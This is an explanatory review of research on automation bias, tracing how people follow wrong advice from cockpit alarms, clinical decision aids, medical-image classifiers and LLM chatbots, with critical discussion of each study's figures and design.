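# Automation bias from early decision aids to large language model assistants

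## What is automation bias, and how does it differ from trust and from sensible reliance?

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated decision aid's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Decision aids are systems that alert, classify or recommend while a person makes the final decision. Psychologists began measuring automation bias in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. Researchers later looked for it in clinics, and then among chatbot users.

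*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes students who followed a moving target with a joystick, as a stand-in for flying, while monitoring a set of gauges. A monitoring aid announced when a gauge entered its red zone and gave the matching instruction. Occasionally the aid reported a gauge in the red when the gauge, in plain view on the same screen, was not. The students knew from their training that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. A student who followed the message anyway made a commission error, which means acting on an aid's wrong advice when other available information contradicts it, whether or not the person checks it. At other times a gauge entered the red zone and the aid gave no message. A student who then overlooked the gauge made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not report it.

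Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, trace the term to a 1996 paper by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who described the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The definition concerns how a person reaches a decision, whether or not the decision is wrong. Someone who follows a correct automated message without checking a gauge shows the same habit as someone who follows a false one, but an experiment that counts errors won't detect it. Someone who checks the gauge carefully but misreads it has made a mistake that isn't automation bias.

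### Trust, reliance and complacency

People often confuse automation bias with trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, namely what the person does with the aid's advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing what people do.

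People can trust an aid without relying on it. Lee and See borrow a framework in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely too much on an aid they underrate. Skitka's students guessed that their aid caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent, yet they still neglected the gauges and missed more of the unannounced events than students who had no aid.

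Reliance is not a fault in itself either. Lee and See define calibration as how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes good performance from bad. A user who has the same moderate confidence in a system on every task may be well calibrated on average and still not know which outputs to check.

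Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Researchers have mostly studied complacency in people who supervise a running system, and automation bias in people who receive a recommendation.

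Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that complacency and automation bias are both largely problems of attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to the ones the automation handles, especially if it has rarely failed. As a result, they miss a breakdown in a monitoring system or accept a bad recommendation from a decision aid. They can also look at an instrument that contradicts the automation without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the evidence that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that training does not easily remove either.

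Skitka tested whether people fail to check a computer's advice, or check it and still side with the computer. Seventy students imagined themselves as pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, while the gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student made 18 choices as Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer, the stated reliability of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. When the two sources differed in reliability, most students chose the more reliable one. Similar scenarios with a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. People who were given both readings had no general preference for the computer, which suggests that the commission errors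 in the simulator came from not checking.

I would not lean on this too heavily.

In the engine scenario, one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges, which the average didn't show. In the car and reactor scenarios, students also favoured whichever source recommended doing something. For the reactor, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The simulator's aid typically recommended an action while the gauges implied that none was needed, so part of what looks like deference to a computer may be a preference for acting. Written scenarios also lack the competing tasks that, according to Parasuraman and Manzey, draw attention away.

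### Misuse and disuse

People also go wrong by ignoring good automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its standard terms for the two errors, misuse for over-reliance on automation and disuse for neglecting or underusing it. They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and point out that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 99 percent of real faults and sounds wrongly in 1 percent of normal checks. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, the alarm will sound falsely about ten times for every true warning, and an operator who starts to ignore it has correctly learned that most of its warnings are false.

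Over-reliance means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Neither term implies that the person was unreasonable, since even a sensible policy of following a good aid will sometimes lead to a wrong answer. "Misuse" often does imply this. Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would have served the person better, but in their experiment they count it case by case, as errors on the items where the aid was wrong.

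In that experiment, students saw about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A "contrast detector" gave its result before they answered. The students erred with probability 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, whether its overall accuracy was 60, 75 or 90 percent. They were therefore more likely to follow the detector when it was wrong than to reject its answer when it was right, although they still rejected most of its wrong answers.

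In companion experiments, students saw the detector's answers only after giving their own. They then chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or the detector's. Among students who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81 percent still chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues take the contrast as indirect evidence that showing advice first invites misuse. The timing may well matter, but the companion experiments also measured a single choice between oneself and the detector, while the others measured a judgement about each slide.

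### Why people might defer to an aid

Mosier and Skitka proposed three explanations, and the simplest is that people save effort. Finding and weighing evidence takes work, and an aid offers a finished answer. In a milder form, the person still thinks but considers less. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which pilots who received a poor flight plan from an aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none. They also recount the 1995 crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia. The crew typed part of a navigation beacon's code, and the flight computer listed a similar beacon at Bogotá first. The crew selected it, and the aircraft turned towards Bogotá and soon hit a mountain.

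Another explanation is that people treat the computer as an authority, giving its answer more weight than their own because they believe it knows better. This predicts disuse as well as misuse, because people who doubt the computer should ignore it even when it is good. In the soldier experiments, 23 percent of the students who bet on themselves wrote as their reason that they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves.

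The remaining proposal is that people share responsibility with the aid, much as they do with colleagues. Psychologists have long found that people try less hard in groups. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Someone who regards the aid as a teammate whose job is to watch the gauges may watch them less.

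Skitka's questionnaire gives some support to the last two ideas. Among 39 students with the aid, those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66), as did those who believed it made them more accurate (0.59). But the students answered after the flights, when they already knew how they had behaved, so the correlations could reflect later justifications rather than causes. The explanations also overlap, because someone who thinks a machine is an expert has a good reason to save effort and leave the monitoring to it.

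### What an experiment has to show

A wrong answer that matches an aid's wrong advice is evidence of automation bias only if the person had better information within reach. Participants in Skitka's simulator clearly did, because an accurate gauge was on the same screen. A person who has no instrument to read, no source to consult and no relevant knowledge is merely misinformed when they follow bad advice.

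The experiment must also show that people err less without the aid. It therefore needs an unaided baseline, a measure of how well comparable people do on the same items alone. Suppose 40 of 100 people give an aid's wrong answer to a question. Their following rate on wrong advice, the share of cases with wrong advice in which the final answer matches it, is 40 percent. If 25 of 100 comparable people give the same wrong answer without the aid, the advice accounts for only about 15 of the 40. The soldier experiment's error probability of 0.27 is ambiguous in this way because it includes both errors the detector caused and errors the students would have made anyway by missing soldiers.

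The baseline for omission errors is straightforward, and Skitka measured it by giving a second group the same events with no aid. As Skitka points out, the same comparison is hard to make for commission errors in a simulator, because a person with no aid has no false message to obey. Without an aid, the rate of these errors would probably be close to zero, since few people would press a button in response to a gauge in its normal range. The rate is much less likely to be close to zero in a quiz or a medical diagnosis, where people often reach wrong answers on their own.

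Some researchers instead use a two-stage design, in which people answer alone, see the advice and then answer again. This lets them measure the reversal rate, which is the share of cases in which a person drops a correct first answer for the aid's wrong one. A reversal is strong evidence that the advice changed the answer. However, the design makes everyone think before seeing the advice, and automation bias is supposed to replace that thinking.

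### Chatbots and the question of persistence

An LLM assistant, or chatbot, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to generate more of it. An alarm reports one condition, and a classifier assigns a case to one of a few categories, so engineers can count each system's hits and false alarms for a given task. A chatbot takes almost any question, and its accuracy can vary greatly from one question to another. It also explains its answers, and a wrong explanation may read as smoothly as a right one. A single reply can be correct in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth. Users often have no separate instrument to check a reply against, so they must draw on their own knowledge or find another source. Omission errors also take a different form, because users can miss what a reply leaves out and may have no list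 of what it should have contained.

It is still unclear whether the bias found in cockpits persists with these systems, partly because the term is now used more broadly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines automation bias as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. That definition is reasonable for policy, where the harm matters more than the thinking that led to it. But it can cover both a student who ignores an accurate gauge and a patient who accepts a chatbot's mistaken account of a drug and has no practical way to check it. Mosier and Skitka's definition fits the student much better than the patient. The measures also vary widely, from missed events in a simulator to wrong quiz answers, reversed diagnoses and questionnaire scores for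 trust. A high number on one measure and a low number on another may reflect the task, the effort of checking or the missing baseline, rather than any difference in how readily people defer to a machine.

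## How often did people follow wrong advice from early decision aids?

In Skitka's simulator study, 80 undergraduates each completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They followed a target, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their symbol passed a marker on a map. Half of the students had the aid, and the other half did the same work without it for comparison. The flights contained 100 events in all. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no message for six that needed a response, and for the other six gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

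Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, or 65 percent. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students underestimated the aid's reliability, so they can't have followed it because they thought it was infallible.

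Students with the aid still scored higher overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events (83.03 against 71.85) and lost about six on the 12 events where the aid failed. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the gains and losses would have cancelled out once it failed on about 20 percent of events, though they would probably have become warier before that. An aid can therefore be worth having even if it produces errors that people hardly ever make alone. But it did not help the students do the rest of the work better. They tracked the target no more accurately than the other group and found the task just as difficult.

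In the discussion section of her report, Skitka mistakenly gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65 percent. They missed an average of 2.44 events, which implies an accuracy of 59 percent, and the trade publication Aviation Today, which covered the experiment in March 2000, puts the missed share at 41 percent. The 65 percent figure may come from the results for wrong instructions, where it is the error rate.

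She also writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and remarks that this is odd given her other results. Her table shows the opposite. The more false instructions a student estimated the aid had given, the fewer he or she had followed (a correlation of −0.44). That is less puzzling, but it does not necessarily mean that low expectations protected the students. They gave their estimates afterwards, and those who had avoided an error by catching a false instruction may have given higher estimates because they remembered it.

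### Crews, training and airline pilots

Airline pilots work in crews, so Skitka ran another experiment with 48 students flying alone and 96 flying in pairs. The aid again failed six times in each of the two ways. In a pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped to monitor while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Some crews were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others were told that they had to. A third group was also told to check, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

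On average, crews missed 1.85 events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither a second person nor the prompt made a detectable difference to either kind of error. The lesson about errors helped only with wrong instructions. Crews that had it followed 2.59 of them, compared with 3.31 for crews with orders to check and 3.84 for crews with the ordinary training. One possible reason is that an instruction on the screen reminds a trained person to check it, while nothing reminds them to look for an event that the aid misses. Crews that had the lesson still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, even though it had described exactly what was about to go wrong.

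The result for pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student doing sums is not much like a second person whose only job is to watch the gauges, though real co-pilots do have other work.

Professional pilots did not obviously do better than students. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them of five other indications they could check for an engine fire. The alerting system then gave a false fire warning, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Since they already knew the rule, teaching it to them again would probably not have helped much.

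The magazine doesn't report how many of these pilots there were or compare them with pilots who lacked the alerting system. In a separate experiment it describes, 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews with equipment that sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that compared how pilots responded to icing with correct advice, wrong advice and no aid. The aid distinguished ice on the wings from ice on the tailplane. One version gave only the diagnosis, and another also recommended a response. With correct advice, pilots responded correctly much more often than they did unaided. With wrong advice, they did worse than unaided, mainly because they followed it even though the way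 the aircraft moved contradicted it. Wrong advice harmed their performance more when the aid also recommended a response.

### How experience of failure changes people's behaviour

Manzey and colleagues studied what happens as people get used to an aid. In their simulation, engineering students supervised the life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on, the aid named the fault, and the student sent a repair order. To check the diagnosis, students clicked on the relevant instruments, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. The software recorded which readings each student opened before deciding.

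For the first experiment, 56 students trained for a day and passed a test on the system's faults. The researchers told the 42 students who had the aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check every diagnosis before acting. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the next one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students, or 43 percent, sent the wrong repair order. Of the 14 students without the aid, one misdiagnosed the same fault.

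Each of the 42 students had used one of three versions of the aid, which ranged from naming the fault to carrying out the whole repair once the student agreed. Between 36 and 50 percent of each group followed the wrong diagnosis. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but with 14 students in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant.

According to the click records, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. This was surprising, since Skitka's written scenarios suggested that people follow bad instructions because they never look at the information that contradicts them. When the readings did not fit, students who caught the error spent longer on each one than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual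 pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who followed the aid had looked at the readings without taking them in.

To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students, stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and then asking what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and six of these had not made all the necessary checks. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but it was much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling their checks. A record that an operator opened the right screens is therefore poor evidence that the operator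 checked the readings.

Half of the students in the second experiment had seen the aid fail once, at the start of the session. Two of these 44 (5 percent) followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 (20 percent) who had seen no failure. Among those who had seen no failure, six of the 22 who first received five correct diagnoses followed the wrong one, as did three of the 22 who first received twenty. That difference could easily be chance, but it does not support the idea that complacency builds up with use.

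The early failure also lowered the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They still opened 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent in the group that had seen no failure. The sessions lasted only a few hours, so they do not show whether one bad experience would still protect people after months of good advice.

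### Diagnosis and prescribing

Some medical researchers used a two-stage design instead. In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) gave 216 doctors and senior medical students difficult cases based on real patients. Each person listed possible diagnoses for nine cases, then entered the findings into one of two programs, ILIAD or Quick Medical Reference. The program returned a ranked list of diseases, and the person could then revise their own list.

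People listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5 percent of cases before using the program and in 45.4 percent afterwards. They added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases and dropped it in 117. The usual figure quoted for these losses is 6 percent, which is their share of all cases. But people had listed the correct diagnosis at first in only 764 cases, and they dropped it in 15 percent of those. Friedman and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered the cases without a computer, so some of the losses and gains may have come from people simply thinking again.

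Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) pooled four studies in *Automation bias*, a systematic review of healthcare research, and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice, a risk ratio of 1.26. If 30 of 100 doctors would get a case wrong without advice, that ratio implies about 38 would with wrong advice. A risk ratio depends heavily on how often people err unaided, so this one may look misleadingly small beside the cockpit results. The ratio was about six for Manzey's first group of students, largely because only one in 14 misdiagnosed the fault without advice.

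In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested the kind of alert that doctors see whenever they order drugs. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each list of drugs contained one dangerous mistake, such as a harmful dose or two drugs that interact. The software warned of the mistake for three patients, gave no alerts for another three, and for the last three missed the mistake and warned against a safe drug instead. The students had a standard drug reference within the program, and the researchers told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check.

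The students missed 49 percent of the mistakes without alerts, 8 percent with correct alerts, and 78 percent with faulty ones. They also withheld 64 percent of the safe drugs that the software wrongly flagged, compared with 7 percent of similar drugs when they had no alerts.

These effects are large, and the comparison with no alerts makes them hard to dismiss. But the missing warning and the false warning always came together, so a student who had just dealt with a false alert may have stopped looking because the problem seemed to be solved. In that case, a system that only failed to warn would do less harm than the 78 percent suggests. The unaided students still missed half of the mistakes, even though they knew that nothing was checking their work, so the faulty alerts worsened checking that was already poor.

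Similar errors occur with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases. In 10 percent of cases the error led to unnecessary drugs.

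### Medical images

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system and made 12 of its 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

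This result compares the radiologists' accuracy with wrong suggestions to their accuracy with right ones, not to their accuracy on the same images without suggestions. It may therefore overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because if right suggestions helped the radiologists, part of the drop is the loss of that help. Radiologists could also give a wrong rating that differed from the one the system suggested. Even so, experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, and it is hard to believe that they would have done so badly without them.

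Large trials of actual screening software give much more favourable results. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 participants, in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under the usual system of two human readers. If readers had been missing many more cancers because the software did not point them out, more should have been found between screening rounds. Slightly fewer were found with AI support, 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76, although that difference could be chance. These results are consistent with Dratsch, because radiologists can be very vulnerable to a wrong suggestion and still do better overall if wrong suggestions are rare enough, just as Skitka's students did.

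*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-stage design to a current image classifier. In the experiment, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, which doctors need to know to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. The specialists first worked alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images with estimates from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, they assessed half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

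Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one common type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 aided assessments, or 7 percent, a specialist who had been correct alone gave an incorrect estimate when the AI's advice was wrong. In 29 assessments, correct AI advice moved a specialist from wrong to right. By this measure, the advice caused slightly more errors than it fixed, although the specialists' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the aid.

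Specialists made these reversals in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The countdown made them lean further towards the AI's estimate in general, and the errors that accompanied reversals were larger with it, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth compared with 19 without it. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary considerably, and someone who put a sample at 27 percent one week might well put it at 23 percent two weeks later without any advice. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task unaided, so they could not measure how often this happens.

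They point out that their 7 percent matches the 6 to 11 percent that Goddard and colleagues found for reversals in other medical fields. The agreement is less informative than it seems, because the denominator is all 560 assessments. In many of these, this kind of error was impossible because the AI was right or the specialist had already been wrong. An aid that is rarely wrong will produce a low percentage even if people follow every mistake it makes.

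### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the spread therefore comes from what researchers counted, but the rates vary widely even when the measure stays the same. Manzey and colleagues mention two earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues, also with a simulated life-support system, in which 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Only 5 percent of Manzey's students did so after an early failure. I doubt that people have a fixed tendency to defer to machines, given this fifteenfold range on such similar tasks.

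The best-supported reason for a low rate is that people had already seen the aid fail. Bahner and colleagues also found that people who had seen failures, for instance during training, relied on the aid less than people who had not. Warnings work less well than this experience, since Skitka, Manzey and Lyell all warned participants that the aid could be wrong and many followed it anyway.

Professional experience also seems to help, at least with medical images, but not enough to remove the problem. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were professionals working with the kind of display they might use every day.

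It is less clear whether aids that do more of the work cause more errors. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots performed worse after a wrong recommendation than after a wrong diagnosis, and Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated military command task. Manzey's first experiment showed no such difference. Lorenz and colleagues even found that people checked more carefully when the aid would act unless they stopped it, perhaps because they had a fixed period to object.

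People do not always carry out checks, even when checking is easy. Skitka's gauges were on the same screen as the false instructions, yet students followed about two-thirds of those instructions. People skip more steps when checks are harder. In Manzey's first experiment, students completed 98 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 percent for the most complex.

Automation bias also occurs when people are not busy. Lyell and colleagues found it in medical students who had one task and plenty of time, although they report that human factors researchers have mostly held that it appears only when people do several tasks at once. Neither interrupting the students nor giving them longer case histories made a difference, but the longer cases were hardly more difficult even without alerts.

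Lyell and colleagues conclude that attempts to counter automation bias have had little success. This is fair for prompting people to verify advice, but too harsh for training them about the bias and exposing them to automation failures, which both reduced commission errors in the experiments by Skitka and Manzey. The studies Lyell and colleagues cite also include a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick on holding people accountable for their decisions, but such a broad conclusion is not a good reason to rule out accountability.

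## How often do members of the public follow wrong answers from LLM assistants?

Automation bias is harder to test with chatbots than with earlier aids because researchers can program a simulated alarm to fail at a set time, but they can't be sure in advance when a chatbot will make a mistake. They have therefore secretly instructed chatbots to answer wrongly, replayed stored wrong answers, or looked for questions that a particular model gets wrong. In most of these experiments, people followed the wrong answers more than half the time, but the rates depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

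### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tests whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

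Participants with the chatbot saw GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the same page as each problem. They could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation either way. It was wrong about half the time.

For the first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory. The 238 who had the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the problems. After consulting it, they gave its answer 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent when it was wrong. The 121 people without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the problems. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent of the problems on which it was set to be right, about 25 percentage points more, and 31.5 percent of those on which it was set to be wrong, about 14 points less.

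The 79.8 percent is higher than the 65 percent of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, but it includes many errors people would have made anyway. People working alone got 54 percent of the problems wrong, and the problems are designed so that most wrong answers are the tempting one. Some participants may have settled on that answer before opening the chat to confirm it. The 14-point loss is better evidence of harm because it accounts for these errors. But it understates the harm to people who asked, because it averages in the 47 percent of problems on which participants didn't open the chat and so never saw the wrong answer.

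Trick questions probably also raise the rate at which people follow wrong answers. The chatbot made the same mistake that people were inclined to make, so its answer rarely looked suspicious. If its answer had been that the ball cost 40 cents, presumably fewer people would have followed it. On the other hand, participants could catch the error by putting the answer back into the problem and seeing that the numbers did not add up, which takes a few seconds for a problem like the bat and ball.

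Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of a chatbot's answer "cognitive surrender", and argue that it goes deeper than automation bias because people stop deliberating altogether. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they surrendered in 73.2 percent of cases by Shaw and Nave's count, rejected the answer and solved the problem in 19.7 percent, and rejected it but were still wrong in 7.1 percent. Shaw and Nave observed commission errors, but did not record whether anyone tried to check the chatbot's answer. Someone who worked through the problem, reached the same wrong answer and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. Many of Manzey's students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the right readings, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a person made no attempt to check.

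The chatbot also made people more confident. In the laboratory, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, even though it was wrong on about half of the problems. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

### Film details that few people remember

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants couldn't work out the answers by reasoning, but they could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would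 be likely to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did.

In the first experiment, 314 people either had no chatbot or could send each question to the live model. Those without the chatbot declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for those with it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in the later experiments the researchers instead showed one of three stored answers to each question. In a repeat with 310 people, those without the chatbot declined 44 percent of the questions, compared with 3 percent for those with it.

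In the three larger experiments, people who were not paid for accuracy got 27.5 percent of the questions right without the chatbot and 9.2 percent right with it. Averaged over the same groups, people declined to answer about 28 percent of the questions without the chatbot and about 1 percent with it. The share of wrong answers therefore rose from about 45 percent to about 89 percent. More than half of that increase came from the drop in declined questions, and the rest came from the drop in correct answers.

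The drop in correct answers is better evidence of automation bias than the drop in "I don't know" answers. Someone who would have answered correctly without the chatbot may have remembered the film and trusted the chatbot over that memory, though some correct answers were surely lucky guesses, since the researchers accepted green, brown or blue for the turtle. Someone who would have written "I don't know" had no memory to check the chatbot's answer against. They could have searched online, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone did. Without payment, participants also had no financial reason to prefer a blank to a wrong answer.

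Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this behaviour can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that, and a person who had found chatbots reliable on film trivia had no obvious reason to expect this one to fail.

The researchers do not report how often people's answers matched the chatbot's, but the chatbot's stored answers allow a rough guess. Two of the 18, a white kit and a green turtle, match answers that the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who copied every stored answer would have scored about 11 percent on average. The unpaid groups with the chatbot scored 10, 11 and 7 percent in the three experiments, which suggests that most people copied most of the time. When they had to ask for the advice, they asked on more than five of the six questions. In the last experiment, where they scored 7 percent, the advice appeared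 automatically, as an AI summary does above search results.

How much the chatbot harmed accuracy depends almost entirely on the choice of model and questions. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to newer chatbots. Based on the list of acceptable answers, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about half. A person who copied ChatGPT-5.5 would have scored 83 percent, about three times the 27.5 percent that people scored alone. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed to measure what happens when a chatbot fails on nearly everything, so the fall from 27.5 to 9.2 percent does not show how often people who use a chatbot end up misinformed.

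### What people do when they have already answered

Neither group of researchers recorded what people with the chatbot would have answered on their own. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) did so in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* by having participants answer each question alone and then again after seeing advice. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants also estimated the number of items in two photographed jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. GPT-4o had written the advice beforehand, and on the LSAT questions the researchers made it right or wrong with equal probability. Participants earned small bonuses for accuracy at both stages, up to 20 percent of their pay.

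LSAT questions require hard reasoning but no outside knowledge. Participants chose the right answer from five options 36 percent of the time at first and 46 percent of the time after seeing the advice. When their first answer differed from the advice, people who saw the plain advice switched to it only somewhat more often when it was right (66 percent of the time) than when it was wrong (56 percent).

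The 56 percent includes many people who switched from one wrong answer to another, since most first answers were wrong, so it does not measure how often people gave up a correct answer. Bo and colleagues count this as over-reliance because the person gained nothing by switching and might have learned more by thinking further. The bonuses may also have encouraged switching. Bo and colleagues point out that someone who was unsure could give their own answer first and the chatbot's second to have two chances of winning a bonus.

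No one could count the contents of the jars, and the photograph offered only a rough check. Advice counted as helpful if it was closer to the truth than the person's first guess. With plain advice, people moved more than halfway towards it in 80 percent of cases when it was helpful and 61 percent when it was not. These figures are weak evidence of a bias, because two people who had each made a rough guess might reasonably settle on something in between, and participants had little way of telling whether the advice was better than their own guess.

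Bo and colleagues also gave some participants one of three modified versions of the advice. One ended with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. Another highlighted in red or pink the words the model had generated with low probability, and explained that the colours marked uncertainty. The last left out the answer. For the LSAT it gave only an argument that pointed to an option, and for the jars it stopped before the final calculation.

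| Version of the advice | LSAT: followed right advice | LSAT: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: followed unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

*For the jars, "followed" means that the person moved more than halfway towards the advice.*

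On the LSAT, highlighting and leaving out the answer both clearly reduced over-reliance. People also followed right advice less often with these versions, though those decreases could be due to chance. In the jar task, people who had to finish the calculation themselves were no more likely to follow helpful advice than unhelpful advice. Under a looser definition that counts any movement towards the advice, they followed helpful advice 67 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent among people who saw the plain version. Many seem to have skipped the calculation.

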